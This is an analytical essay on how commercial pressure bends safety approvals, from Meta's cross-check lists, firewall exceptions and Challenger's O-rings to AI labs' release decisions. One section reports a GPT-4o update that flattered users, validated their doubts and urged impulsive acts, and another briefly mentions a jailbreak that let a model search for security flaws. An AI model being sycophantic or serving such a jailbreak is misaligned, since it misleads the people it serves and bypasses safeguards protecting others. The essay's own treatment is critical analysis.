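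Until September 2020, most Facebook employees could add a name to the cross-check lists. Fortune (2021) reported that cross-check covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, although Facebook had told its Oversight Board, the outside group that reviews its decisions, that it affected a "small number of decisions". Both statements could be true, since Facebook reviewed only several thousand cross-checked cases a day, but the Board complained that the company had misled it by leaving so much out. A list will grow if thousands of people can add to it and nobody regularly removes names, even if each addition seems reasonable. By October 2021, after Facebook had restricted who could add names, about 550,000 users and other entities were on the lists for guaranteed extra review. That count and the 5.8 million may not cover exactly the same protections.

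The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, from December 2022, reports that when one of these users posted something that seemed to break the rules, the post stayed up during as many as five reviews, and Meta kept it if any reviewer found it acceptable. Decisions took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and 222 days in one case. Meta acknowledged that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so even a correct removal often came after most of the views.

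In 2021 Meta added a second kind of cross-check, for posts by any user that an algorithm judged likely to be mistaken removals. The same regional teams handled both kinds, and they did not have time for all of them:

| | Listed accounts | Posts chosen by the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
| If no one reviews the post | It stays up | Meta removes it after two to four days |
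| Share of reviewed posts found acceptable | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

The last row supports part of Meta's case. Most of the ordinary users' posts that got a second review were acceptable, so the first reviews had been too strict with them and the extra reviews were worthwhile. But Meta gave the guaranteed review and the more lenient default to the listed accounts. In some periods, 70% of those accounts' flagged posts broke the rules and stayed up while awaiting review.

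The Board concluded that Meta had designed the programme mainly around its business interests. A company could qualify by spending or generating enough money on Meta's platforms. Meta also gave higher priority to users whose complaints might reach the chief executive, so its procedure formalised the fear of complaints described in Prendergast's model. Meta told the Board that it generally preferred leaving up too much content from these users to removing too much, because of "the perception of censorship".

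Wrongly silencing a politician or a news organisation can do real damage, so some preference for prominent users may be right. The Oversight Board could not judge how well Meta balanced that risk against the harm of leaving posts up, because Meta provided no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. In one case, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and the video drew 56 million views before Meta removed it. Meta did not disable his account, which was the usual penalty.

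Cross-check also shows that a division of work can be incomplete. In its reply to the Board, Meta said that its operations group managed the lists and was separate from the group that deals with governments. But Meta's legal and partnerships teams decided who was eligible for three of the six categories, so employees who look after business partners could help choose who got the extra protection. Meta agreed to separate business partners from people listed on human rights grounds where possible, but said that business considerations would always play some part and that all its teams ultimately report to the same leadership.

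### YouTube's public-interest exception

YouTube has long left up some videos that break its rules if they have enough educational, scientific or artistic value. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), which reprints a New York Times report, describes how the company widened this exception in December 2024. Moderators had been removing public-interest videos if a quarter of the content broke the rules, but the new guidance raised the limit to half. An hour-long political discussion could then include up to 30 minutes of prohibited material instead of 15.

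The guidance also changed what moderators should do when unsure about a video, from removing it to consulting a superior. This made removing a video slower than leaving it up. One training example was a video that falsely claimed Covid vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube's trust and safety team had left it up, reasoning that the public interest outweighed the risk of harm.

It is much less clear that growth targets caused this change. YouTube introduced it about six weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, when Republicans were pressing platforms to moderate less. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, blamed profit, arguing that looser rules save platforms money on moderation and keep more content online for users. YouTube said it updates its guidance as public debate changes. The training material fits all three explanations, but it shows that the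 people in charge of safety changed the standard themselves, rather than individual moderators gradually giving way.

YouTube tightened other rules in the same period. In 2025 it banned content that directs people to gambling websites, and in the first three months of the year it removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse, 22% more than a year earlier. The rise is weak evidence of stricter moderation, because people may also have uploaded more such videos. YouTube had not announced the new threshold, but in December 2025 it expanded the description of public-interest exceptions in its published guidelines (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

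### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has also changed who approves its new features. For years, a feature could not reach users until risk assessors had considered whether it might violate privacy, hurt children or spread harmful content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) uses internal documents to describe a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The product team fills in a questionnaire, and an AI system usually responds at once with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, and in most cases the product team decides whether to ask for it.

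This plan moves part of the approver's job to the deployer. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and Zvika Krieger, its former director of responsible innovation, said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises" that missed serious risks. Even an impartial AI reviewer would depend on answers from a team that wants to launch, and it couldn't assess a danger that the questionnaire doesn't cover and the team doesn't mention.

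Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. The documents show that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. If Meta kept the same number of reviewers and they handled only the remaining 10% of cases, they could spend ten times as long on each. Whether the plan makes reviews worse depends on how Meta uses the time it saves and whether the hard cases still reach a person.

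The rollout was under way in April and May 2025. Allyn and Bond had no data on whether features approved under the new system caused more harm. The motive is clearer, because Meta's chief privacy officer for product wrote that the company was "empowering product teams", and the plan was part of a wider effort to move faster against competitors such as TikTok and OpenAI. Growth pressure can evidently change who approves features, even if it has no effect on any individual approver's judgment.

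### When platforms tightened

Revenue can also be a reason to enforce the rules. YouTube has policed videos partly to keep the platform safe for advertisers. In 2022, Meta told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams upset public figures and advertisers. Scams that hurt only ordinary users got less attention. Pressure from customers can therefore make a company stricter, but mainly about harms that its important customers notice.

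Scandals have had some effect too. After foreign groups placed fake political ads on Facebook during the 2016 US election, in 2018 the company began checking the identity of anyone buying a political ad. But Facebook had already introduced some of its restrictions on cross-check before the Wall Street Journal exposed the programme in September 2021. It had limited who could add users to the list a year earlier, and in May 2021 it stopped giving listed users time to delete a post and avoid a penalty. It said it did so out of concern for fairness and legitimacy.

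The clearest case of tightening under outside pressure comes from Taiwan. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), another reprint of Reuters' reporting, reports that Taiwan ordered platforms to verify the identity of all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there, and the company rushed to comply. Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, though it had also introduced its own detection system and a portal for reports. In Meta's tests, verification led to a smaller immediate fall, of up to 29%, in the places that required it.

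But Meta's advertising system showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries instead, which moved the harm there and recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff saw that only worldwide verification would solve the problem, and estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to introduce and reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. They planned to announce it in the first half of 2025, but the company postponed the announcement and then cancelled it, and the documents don't explain why.

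Outside pressure can also improve appearances more than enforcement. Japanese regulators were checking Meta's performance by searching its public ad library, and Meta feared that Japan would pass a similar law. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that the library's Japanese users most often entered to find scam ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the suspicious ads they found. This removed real scams, but it also made the platform look cleaner than it was in the results that Meta believed regulators were seeing. Stone said there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads. Japan did not introduce the law.

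### How far leaked documents can show the cause

Researchers who study drug approvals have to infer pressure from the timing of decisions, but leaked documents can contain the reason someone gave at the time. One Meta employee wrote that the company would not punish its advertising partners because it would lose too much revenue. That is direct evidence of a performance motive for one decision. The decision would be hard to explain as learning, since the staff already knew that the ads broke the rules.

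The documents are a poor guide to how often this happened. The people who leaked and reported them probably chose the most striking ones, and Meta says the documents distort its work against fraud. A company that had rejected a hundred requests to go easy on an advertiser might have left few memorable documents. An email about a revenue limit also doesn't show what the team would have done without the limit. The China case comes closest to showing this, because enforcement rose and fell within the same company, but Meta changed several things at once and the documents don't fully explain Zuckerberg's role.

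Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that no platform publishes how common scams are on its service. Meta says user reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months, but that could mean either that there were fewer scams or that people had stopped bothering to report them. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users. Counts of removed ads are also ambiguous because they rise both when enforcement improves and when there are more scams to remove.

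Court cases may eventually produce a less selective set of documents. Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that the company profits from scam ads and had helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). In a separate case the month before, Meta asked a court to dismiss claims over scam ads, arguing that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping every user from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

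## Why do security exceptions pile up?

Facebook let most of its employees add names to the cross-check lists, and the lists grew to cover millions of users. Company security teams have a similar problem with exceptions, which are recorded permissions to break a rule that otherwise stays in force. Each exception is supposed to have a date, a reason and a signature, so the records should show why exceptions keep piling up.

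Suppose a company doesn't let outsiders connect to its internal servers. Its warehouse buys new stock-control software, and for the first three months the supplier needs to reach one server to fix faults. The warehouse manager asks the security team for an exception. A security engineer limits the exception to that server and one of the supplier's IP addresses, and describes the risk in writing. The head of logistics signs as the risk owner, the person who answers for any harm. The engineer then adds a rule to the firewall, which controls connections in and out of the company's network, and records the exception in a register with an expiry date of 30 June.

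The risk owner, who signs the exception, is often a manager on the side that wants it, on the theory that whoever benefits should also answer for the risk. This only partly separates approvers from deployers, because the engineer can object but the risk owner is judged on deliveries.

In June the software still has faults, so the head of logistics renews the exception until September. In August the supplier's address changes and the warehouse stops. To avoid a repeat, the engineer opens the server to every address the supplier owns. By September the head of logistics has moved to another job and nobody reads the reminder. The register lists the exception as expired, but it isn't linked to the firewall, which still lets the supplier in. A year later the company changes suppliers and nobody tells the security team.

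An engineer who later finds the rule has little reason to close it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that closing it would break something and cause a $20,000 outage, while leaving it open creates a 0.1% chance each year of a $5 million break-in. Closing the rule would cost the company $1,000 on average and save it $5,000 a year. But the engineer would take all the blame for an outage and only a share of it for a break-in.

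### What researchers found in firewalls

Companies rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules, but Avishai Wool, an engineer at Tel Aviv University, has studied two collections of them. The first had 37 sets of rules from 2000 and 2001. According to *Provably Secure Networks* (2017), they averaged 144 rules each, and the largest had 2,671. The second had 84 sets from 2003 to 2005. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), he checked these for 36 kinds of error, all breaches of well-established security guidelines.

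About 42% of the firewalls let outsiders reach Microsoft file-sharing services that internet worms often attacked. More than 60% had at least one rule that allowed any kind of traffic to any destination. Some errors were probably slips, since one brand of firewall opened every port if an administrator forgot to type a port number.

Wool also gave each firewall a complexity score, based mainly on the length of its configuration, and found that the number of kinds of error was roughly 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10. A firewall with a score of 100 would have about 6 kinds of error, and one with 1,000 about 14. Wool counted each kind of error once, however many rules contained it, and a longer list has more chances to include each kind, so the increase doesn't show that administrators get more careless as the rules pile up. But an attacker may need only one bad opening, so a long list can be more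 dangerous even if its rules are no worse on average. Wool recommends protecting a new part of the network with its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one.

The companies in the second study had all bought software to audit their firewall rules, some apparently because they could no longer manage them, so their rules were probably worse than average. Wool saw each firewall only once, so the study can't show how fast the lists grew, or whether someone approved the bad rules under pressure or just forgot to remove them.

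The people who run a firewall may not know why a rule is there. *Provably Secure Networks* examines the firewall of one group at the Technical University of Munich, which had about 2,983 rules in November 2013, including many exceptions to the general policy of keeping outsiders away from internal machines. It adds that a firewall's rules often serve as their own documentation. When they do, an engineer can see what a rule allows, but not who wanted it or how long they wanted it for.

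### Access that outlasts the job

Employees accumulate permissions too. In *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, Sinclair, Smith and colleagues report on visits to several banks in the 2000s, including three weeks with one investment bank's security group. They heard of cases in which 50% to 90% of the people who could open a particular data store also still had access to information they no longer needed. Security staff joked that they could trace an employee's career from the permissions that person had collected.

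Some of this access was excessive from the start. When people joined a department, the bank often gave them the same permissions as whoever there had the most. In other cases the access was appropriate until the person's job changed. Sinclair and colleagues give the example of a clerk who writes cheques and is promoted, but keeps the old access to help out at busy times. If the new job includes editing the records of those cheques, the clerk can steal money and hide the theft.

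The investment bank reviewed access to its most important financial applications and cut most employees' permissions by 30% to 50%. Employees checked their own access before their managers did and gave up 15% of their access to applications. Much of that access had probably remained because nobody had asked about it, since people who had fought for it would hardly have given it up so easily. But employees also knew that their managers would check next, and giving up access made a good impression.

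The 30% to 50% figure overstates the excess, because many employees lost access they needed. Some didn't recognise an application from its description in the review. Others gave up one application without knowing that another depended on it. Such mistakes make people wary of the next review.

Employees' needs also changed faster than the bank could check them. During a few months of the review, one group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its structure. In another group, 158 people changed jobs within a few weeks. The reviewers therefore had to work from an outdated snapshot of the organisation.

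Other evidence on excess access is weaker. In a 2008 survey of 700 American IT practitioners, 78% thought employees got access to data they did not need, according to *IT firms report widespread data risks*. The survey measured opinions, and the company that paid for it sold software for managing access.

Security people often complain that managers confirm these lists without reading them. SecurityWeek describes companies that pester managers until they finish their reviews and remove the "select all" button so managers can't approve everything with one click. But the article gives no figure for how many managers approve lists unread, and good measurements of this are hard to find. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) shows why they might. In interviews, people who did such reviews described long, technical lists that arrived often. The researchers then tested a clearer screen with 340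 participants. It made reviews more efficient than two commercial systems in five of seven scenarios, but it improved accuracy in only one of seven tasks and reduced it in another.

ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* advises companies to track the share of permissions that each review removes, and to consider reviewing less often if few change. That makes sense if managers read the lists, but few permissions will also change if they don't, and the company will then cut back the reviews that most need attention. A company could check whether managers are reading the lists by planting some permissions it knows are unnecessary and counting how many they remove.

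### Rules that people work around

Refusing more exceptions would shorten the register, but it might not make the company safer. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort of complying against what they personally gained from it. Beautement and colleagues describe their tolerance for that effort as a budget, and compliance falls once the rules have used it up.

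Suppose employees will put up with 20 minutes of security work a day and the existing rules take 15. If the company adds a rule that takes 10 more, employees will start skipping a rule, probably the most annoying one rather than the least important. Similarly, if the security team refuses to let the supplier in, the warehouse manager might email the supplier a copy of the data from a private account. The security team would then have one fewer exception but wouldn't know that the data had left the company.

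A growing register can therefore be a good sign, if people have started asking permission for things they used to do in secret. It is hard to tell how common such workarounds are, because employees have reasons to hide them and the research relies on what they are willing to tell an interviewer. *Comply or die is dead*, which describes later interviews with 126 employees, also identifies a conflict between security and productive work as a reason for breaking the rules.

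The people who approve access changes also feel that conflict. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, found that organisations put them under pressure, and that they lean towards either business or security depending on their position.

### Microsoft's sign-in flaw

A permission is harder to withdraw once customers have built their work around it. In 2016 Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, was investigating a break-in at a large technology company when he found a weakness in a product that millions of people used to sign in at work. According to a 2024 ProPublica investigation, an intruder who had taken over a customer's server could steal a key from it and forge passes to the customer's cloud accounts, leaving little trace. Harris wanted Microsoft to tell customers to turn off a popular feature, which let employees sign in once for everything,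 until the company had a permanent fix.

Microsoft's security response centre declined to act, arguing that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server. Former employees told ProPublica that the centre was understaffed, received hundreds or thousands of reports a month, and looked for reasons not to fix things.

Harris then went to the product team. By his account, a manager there objected that a public warning would alert attackers. The manager also said the change would stop federal employees from using their required smart cards to log in to the cloud and could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. Harris recalls the manager saying that it "was a business decision, not a technical one".

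Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used this weakness, among others, to take data from US government agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said that its assessment had gone through several reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". Some evidence supports this. In 2017, when the security firm CyberArk described the same weakness to a private group of about ten researchers, the others were dismissive. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also told the Senate that the hackers had used it in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by then. Harris now works for a competitor, and his is the only account of his conversation with the product manager, who did not return ProPublica's calls. But three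 former colleagues remember Harris complaining about the decision at the time.

The smart-card problem was a real drawback of Harris's proposal, and a careful approver would have considered it. Losing the Pentagon contract would have hurt Microsoft, but the contract had no bearing on how much danger its customers were in. Most of the reason to worry about alerting attackers disappeared when CyberArk published the method in 2017, yet by Harris's account the product team still did not change its mind. That makes commercial pressure a more plausible explanation, although the team may also have thought an attack was unlikely.

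### The shuttle's O-rings

NASA's waivers for the space shuttle are much more fully documented. The shuttle Challenger was destroyed shortly after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the cause to a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through each joint.

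NASA required most of the shuttle's systems to survive the failure of one part. By the end of 1982, tests had convinced managers at its Marshall centre, which ran the booster project, that the second O-ring in the booster joints might not seal if the first failed. In March 1983, a week before the next flight, NASA waived the requirement for the joints. Interviews with two officials suggested that it had done so to let the flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied this.

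The engineers had expected no damage to the rings. When some came back burned, Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying with that margin of about 5%. Then a ring from an April 1985 flight was found to have lost 0.171 inches. It had never sealed, and the gas had damaged the backup ring too.

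Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint. By Marshall's own definition, the constraint should have stayed in place until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not happen on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for all seven flights that followed, including Challenger's last. He told the commission that the constraint required him only to present the latest data before each launch and check that the earlier analysis still held. He was also responsible for having the boosters ready to launch, so he was both approver and deployer. NASA's senior shuttle managers apparently didn't know the constraint existed.

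Marshall's register of open problems also failed. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution to this one, but the company requested closure anyway. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, told the commission he had been asked to. Mulloy said he turned the request down, but staff marked the problem as closed five days before the launch. He said this mistake was why the constraint was missing from the review of Challenger's flight. A company that rewards people for clearing old exceptions could also end up closing entries for dangers that remain.

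The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the forecast cold, and their managers overruled them. All four earlier flights with O-ring temperatures of 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and Challenger's rings were at about 31°F. The managers missed this pattern because they compared only the flights with damage.

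*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, reports that the Challenger commission concluded managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejects the idea that they knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. After studying a huge archive of NASA and Thiokol documents, she concluded that the managers had followed the agency's rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her view that the commission mistook a formal waiver procedure for recklessness.

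Vaughan calls what happened the "normalization of deviance". Each time the engineers found damage, they treated it as a new danger, analysed it and decided it was acceptable. They then judged the next damage against what they had already accepted. Pressure to fly still mattered in this account, since NASA had persuaded Congress to fund the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would bring in money. But the pressure shaped what seemed reasonable before anyone consciously weighed safety against the schedule.

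Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of Vaughan's argument persuasive but objects that people can follow the rules and still be guilty of misconduct. Vaughan also had limited access to what happened inside Thiokol. Its engineers opposed a launch without firm data, which was very unusual and suggests to Meiksins that they may have been more worried beforehand than Vaughan implies.

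If Vaughan is right, approvers who had given in to pressure would sincerely deny it, so their decisions are more informative than their answers. NASA's tests eventually showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. But the ring from the April 1985 flight had lost more than that, and NASA kept launching.

### Three reasons a list grows

A list of exceptions can grow because approvers give in to pressure, because nobody has the job of removing old entries, or because the organisation needs more of them. Suppose a company approves 10 justified exceptions a month, and each is needed for one year. This is what its register would look like after five years if one thing changed at the start:

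| What happens | Exceptions in force | Should not be there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 justified a month, closed on time | 120 | 0 |
| Need doubles to 20 a month, closed on time | 240 | 0 |
| Pressure adds 10 unjustified a month, closed on time | 240 | 120 |
| 10 justified a month, never closed | 600 | 480 |

Greater need and greater pressure produce the same total, so the length of the list doesn't show which one caused it. The last company has the most exceptions that should not be there, even though its approvers never made a bad decision or approved a request they had earlier refused. It may not be the least safe company, because one dangerous exception approved under pressure could matter more than hundreds of forgotten ones.

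The bank study is the best evidence that permissions pile up because nobody removes them, since employees gave up so many as soon as someone asked. It also shows real changes in need, but it can't show how much of the original access was approved by managers under pressure. Wool's firewall data can't distinguish among the three causes. The Microsoft and Challenger cases contain direct evidence of pressure, but people investigated them because they ended badly, so they don't show how often pressure leads to an exception.

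A company with a good register of its exceptions could better tell why they piled up. A second reviewer could check a sample of them against the standard in force when each was signed. Any that fell short would point to pressure or honest mistakes. For the rest, the firewall's logs would show which openings still carried traffic. An opening that had carried none for a year would probably be a leftover, unless the company was keeping it for emergencies. The same check would work on the allow rules that programmers write for coding agents, if someone had recorded when and why each rule was written.

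## What have AI labs done when a safety decision stood in the way of a release?

Like Lawrence Mulloy at NASA, the chief executive of an AI lab is both approver and deployer, and has to weigh safety staff's doubts about a new model against the reasons to launch it. In recent cases, labs have sometimes launched despite these doubts and sometimes waited, and one lab rewrote the rule that might have required it to wait.

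### Who can stop a release?

Under the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards first. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up, the chief executive's decision, and that the company's leaders may decide without it. The same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose whether to reappoint them. Short terms seemed to make the electricity regulators in Leaver's study more lenient, and members of this group have a more direct reason to be agreeable, because the executives who want a launch also decide whether they stay in the group.

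In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI promises in it not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But the new framework refers readers to the older one for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, so the chief executive is still the highest decision-maker below the board.

Anthropic's policy, last revised in July 2026, gives the "ultimate determination" to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Read literally, the policy requires both to approve, so the officer could block a release. But the officer is an Anthropic employee, and the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them. The board and the oversight trust have to approve only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models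 already pose.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the fourth version since 2024. Before a general release, the company has to make a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must then approve it. This body has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group because the release needs its consent, but its actual power depends largely on who sits on it and whether the chief executive can replace them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement.

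In 2026, the US government stopped a release more clearly than any approver inside a lab did. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable model for the general public. Trusted organisations could use a version with fewer safeguards, called Mythos. Three days later, the government barred non-US citizens from using either version. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that let Fable search for security flaws. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it withdrew access from everyone.

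Anthropic had to comply with the government's restrictions, although it called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models gave attackers just as much help. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic had developed a system to detect and block such jailbreak attempts. That month OpenAI also delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, though it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

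### A ChatGPT update that testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to ship an update to GPT-4o, a model used daily in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from being sycophantic, or too eager to please.

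Before the launch, automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who tried the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but the company had no launch test for it.

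OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against vague unease, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

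The user trial was badly suited to catching this problem. Its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. Users' enthusiasm was also mainly evidence of the update's value to them (*B* in the approver's calculation), while the testers' unease was evidence about the chance that it would do harm (*p*).

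OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". Its account mentions no deadline, revenue target or argument with executives, so it is weak evidence of performance pressure in the usual sense. It also doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If they have doubts about every update, a company that waited each time would release very little. Since OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, it could reasonably take more risk than with a model that might help someone carry out an attack before anyone noticed.

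OpenAI's rules also put the testers at a disadvantage. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to treat personality, reliability and similar issues as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates earlier. The promise gives testers' doubts more weight, but testers still don't decide whether to launch.

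### Anthropic narrows its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under that month's revision, it promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In the current version, these are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

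Anthropic has made two promises. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary. Neither promise applies if one close competitor is careless, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

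To illustrate Anthropic's reasoning, suppose two labs have similar models that could help with the same attacks. If only one lab released its model, that would do 8 units of harm and bring 3 of benefit, so it would be a mistake. But once one lab has released, a release by the other adds only 2 units of harm and another 3 of benefit, so it looks worthwhile. Together, the two releases do 10 units of harm and bring 6 of benefit, so it would have been better if neither lab had released.

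Promises that depend on what competitors do make sense here, because each lab should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. But a lab may stop holding back merely because it expects the other to release. Anthropic wrote that it feared a careful lab would pause while careless ones went ahead, a situation that had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore based the revision on a forecast about competitors, rather than on evidence that its own models had become safer.

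Critics saw Anthropic's loosened promise to pause development as giving in to competition. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". But Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* also describes how Anthropic had just refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic was therefore willing to lose an important customer over a safety rule in the same period that it loosened its promise. Competition can still explain the revision, because refusing one customer harms a lab far less than stopping development while its rivals continue.

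If approvers only ever gave way, one would expect their rules to move in one direction. The list of changes published by Anthropic (2026), together with the policy's own change log, shows movement in both:

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next danger level in advance | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
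| May 2025 | No required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model | |
| February 2026 | Narrower promise to pause | Regular public reports on risk |
| April 2026 | | Oversight trust can request an outside review of those reports |
| July 2026 | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts the public version |

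The biggest removal matters more than the 2026 additions because it concerns when Anthropic has to stop. The additions mostly concern what the company has to write down and who may check it. A public report can make a bad decision embarrassing, but the same people still make the decision.

In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy to extend the deadline for a round of tests from three months to six, after missing the old deadline by three days. It said the shorter deadline had forced teams to test often instead of testing well, which is plausible given what happened to drug reviews near their deadlines. Anthropic also found that some tests had not been designed to show the safety margin the old policy required. The new version made that requirement more general, and Anthropic said nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

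Each explanation may be right, but a company that changes the rules it struggles to meet will rarely stay in breach of them for long. Anthropic seems aware of this danger, and says in its current policy that it will try not to weaken its published safety goals simply because it has failed to reach them.

### Fewer blocked questions

When a safeguard flags a question put to Fable, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's customers complained that this happened too often. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among different AI models, said this was partly why his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

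On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Anthropic said medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and might publish its prospectus the following week, so it had a strong reason to keep customers happy.

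A fall in interventions could mean that the classifier had got better at recognising harmless questions, or that Anthropic had raised the bar for intervening. Suppose users ask 100,000 biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the original classifier flags 2,000. An 85% cut leaves 300, but these could be made up in different ways:

| | Dangerous questions flagged | Harmless questions flagged | Total flagged |
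| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 90 | 1,910 | 2,000 |
| More accurate classifier | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Original classifier with a higher bar | 60 | 240 | 300 |

Customers would be almost equally pleased with either change, but the second lets through four times as many dangerous questions, 40 instead of 10. Counting false alarms doesn't help much to tell the changes apart either, because false alarms fall by almost 90% in both cases. In covering Anthropic's figures, Axios wrote of fewer interventions, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* described the 60% as a reduction in false positives. Neither description shows whether the new safeguards miss more attacks. Finding out would require testing the old and new safeguards on the same set of dangerous questions.

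Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* attributes the wider access partly to better classifiers, which suggests that accuracy explains at least part of the change. It also says that Fable still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design instead of answering them, because the answers could serve both medicine and weapons. As a result, professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use the model for their work, so Anthropic evidently hadn't opened up the whole subject to please its customers. But the same account says Anthropic aims to get Fable's abilities to as many users as possible, as quickly as possible, so the company could also have decided that some borderline questions were worth the risk.

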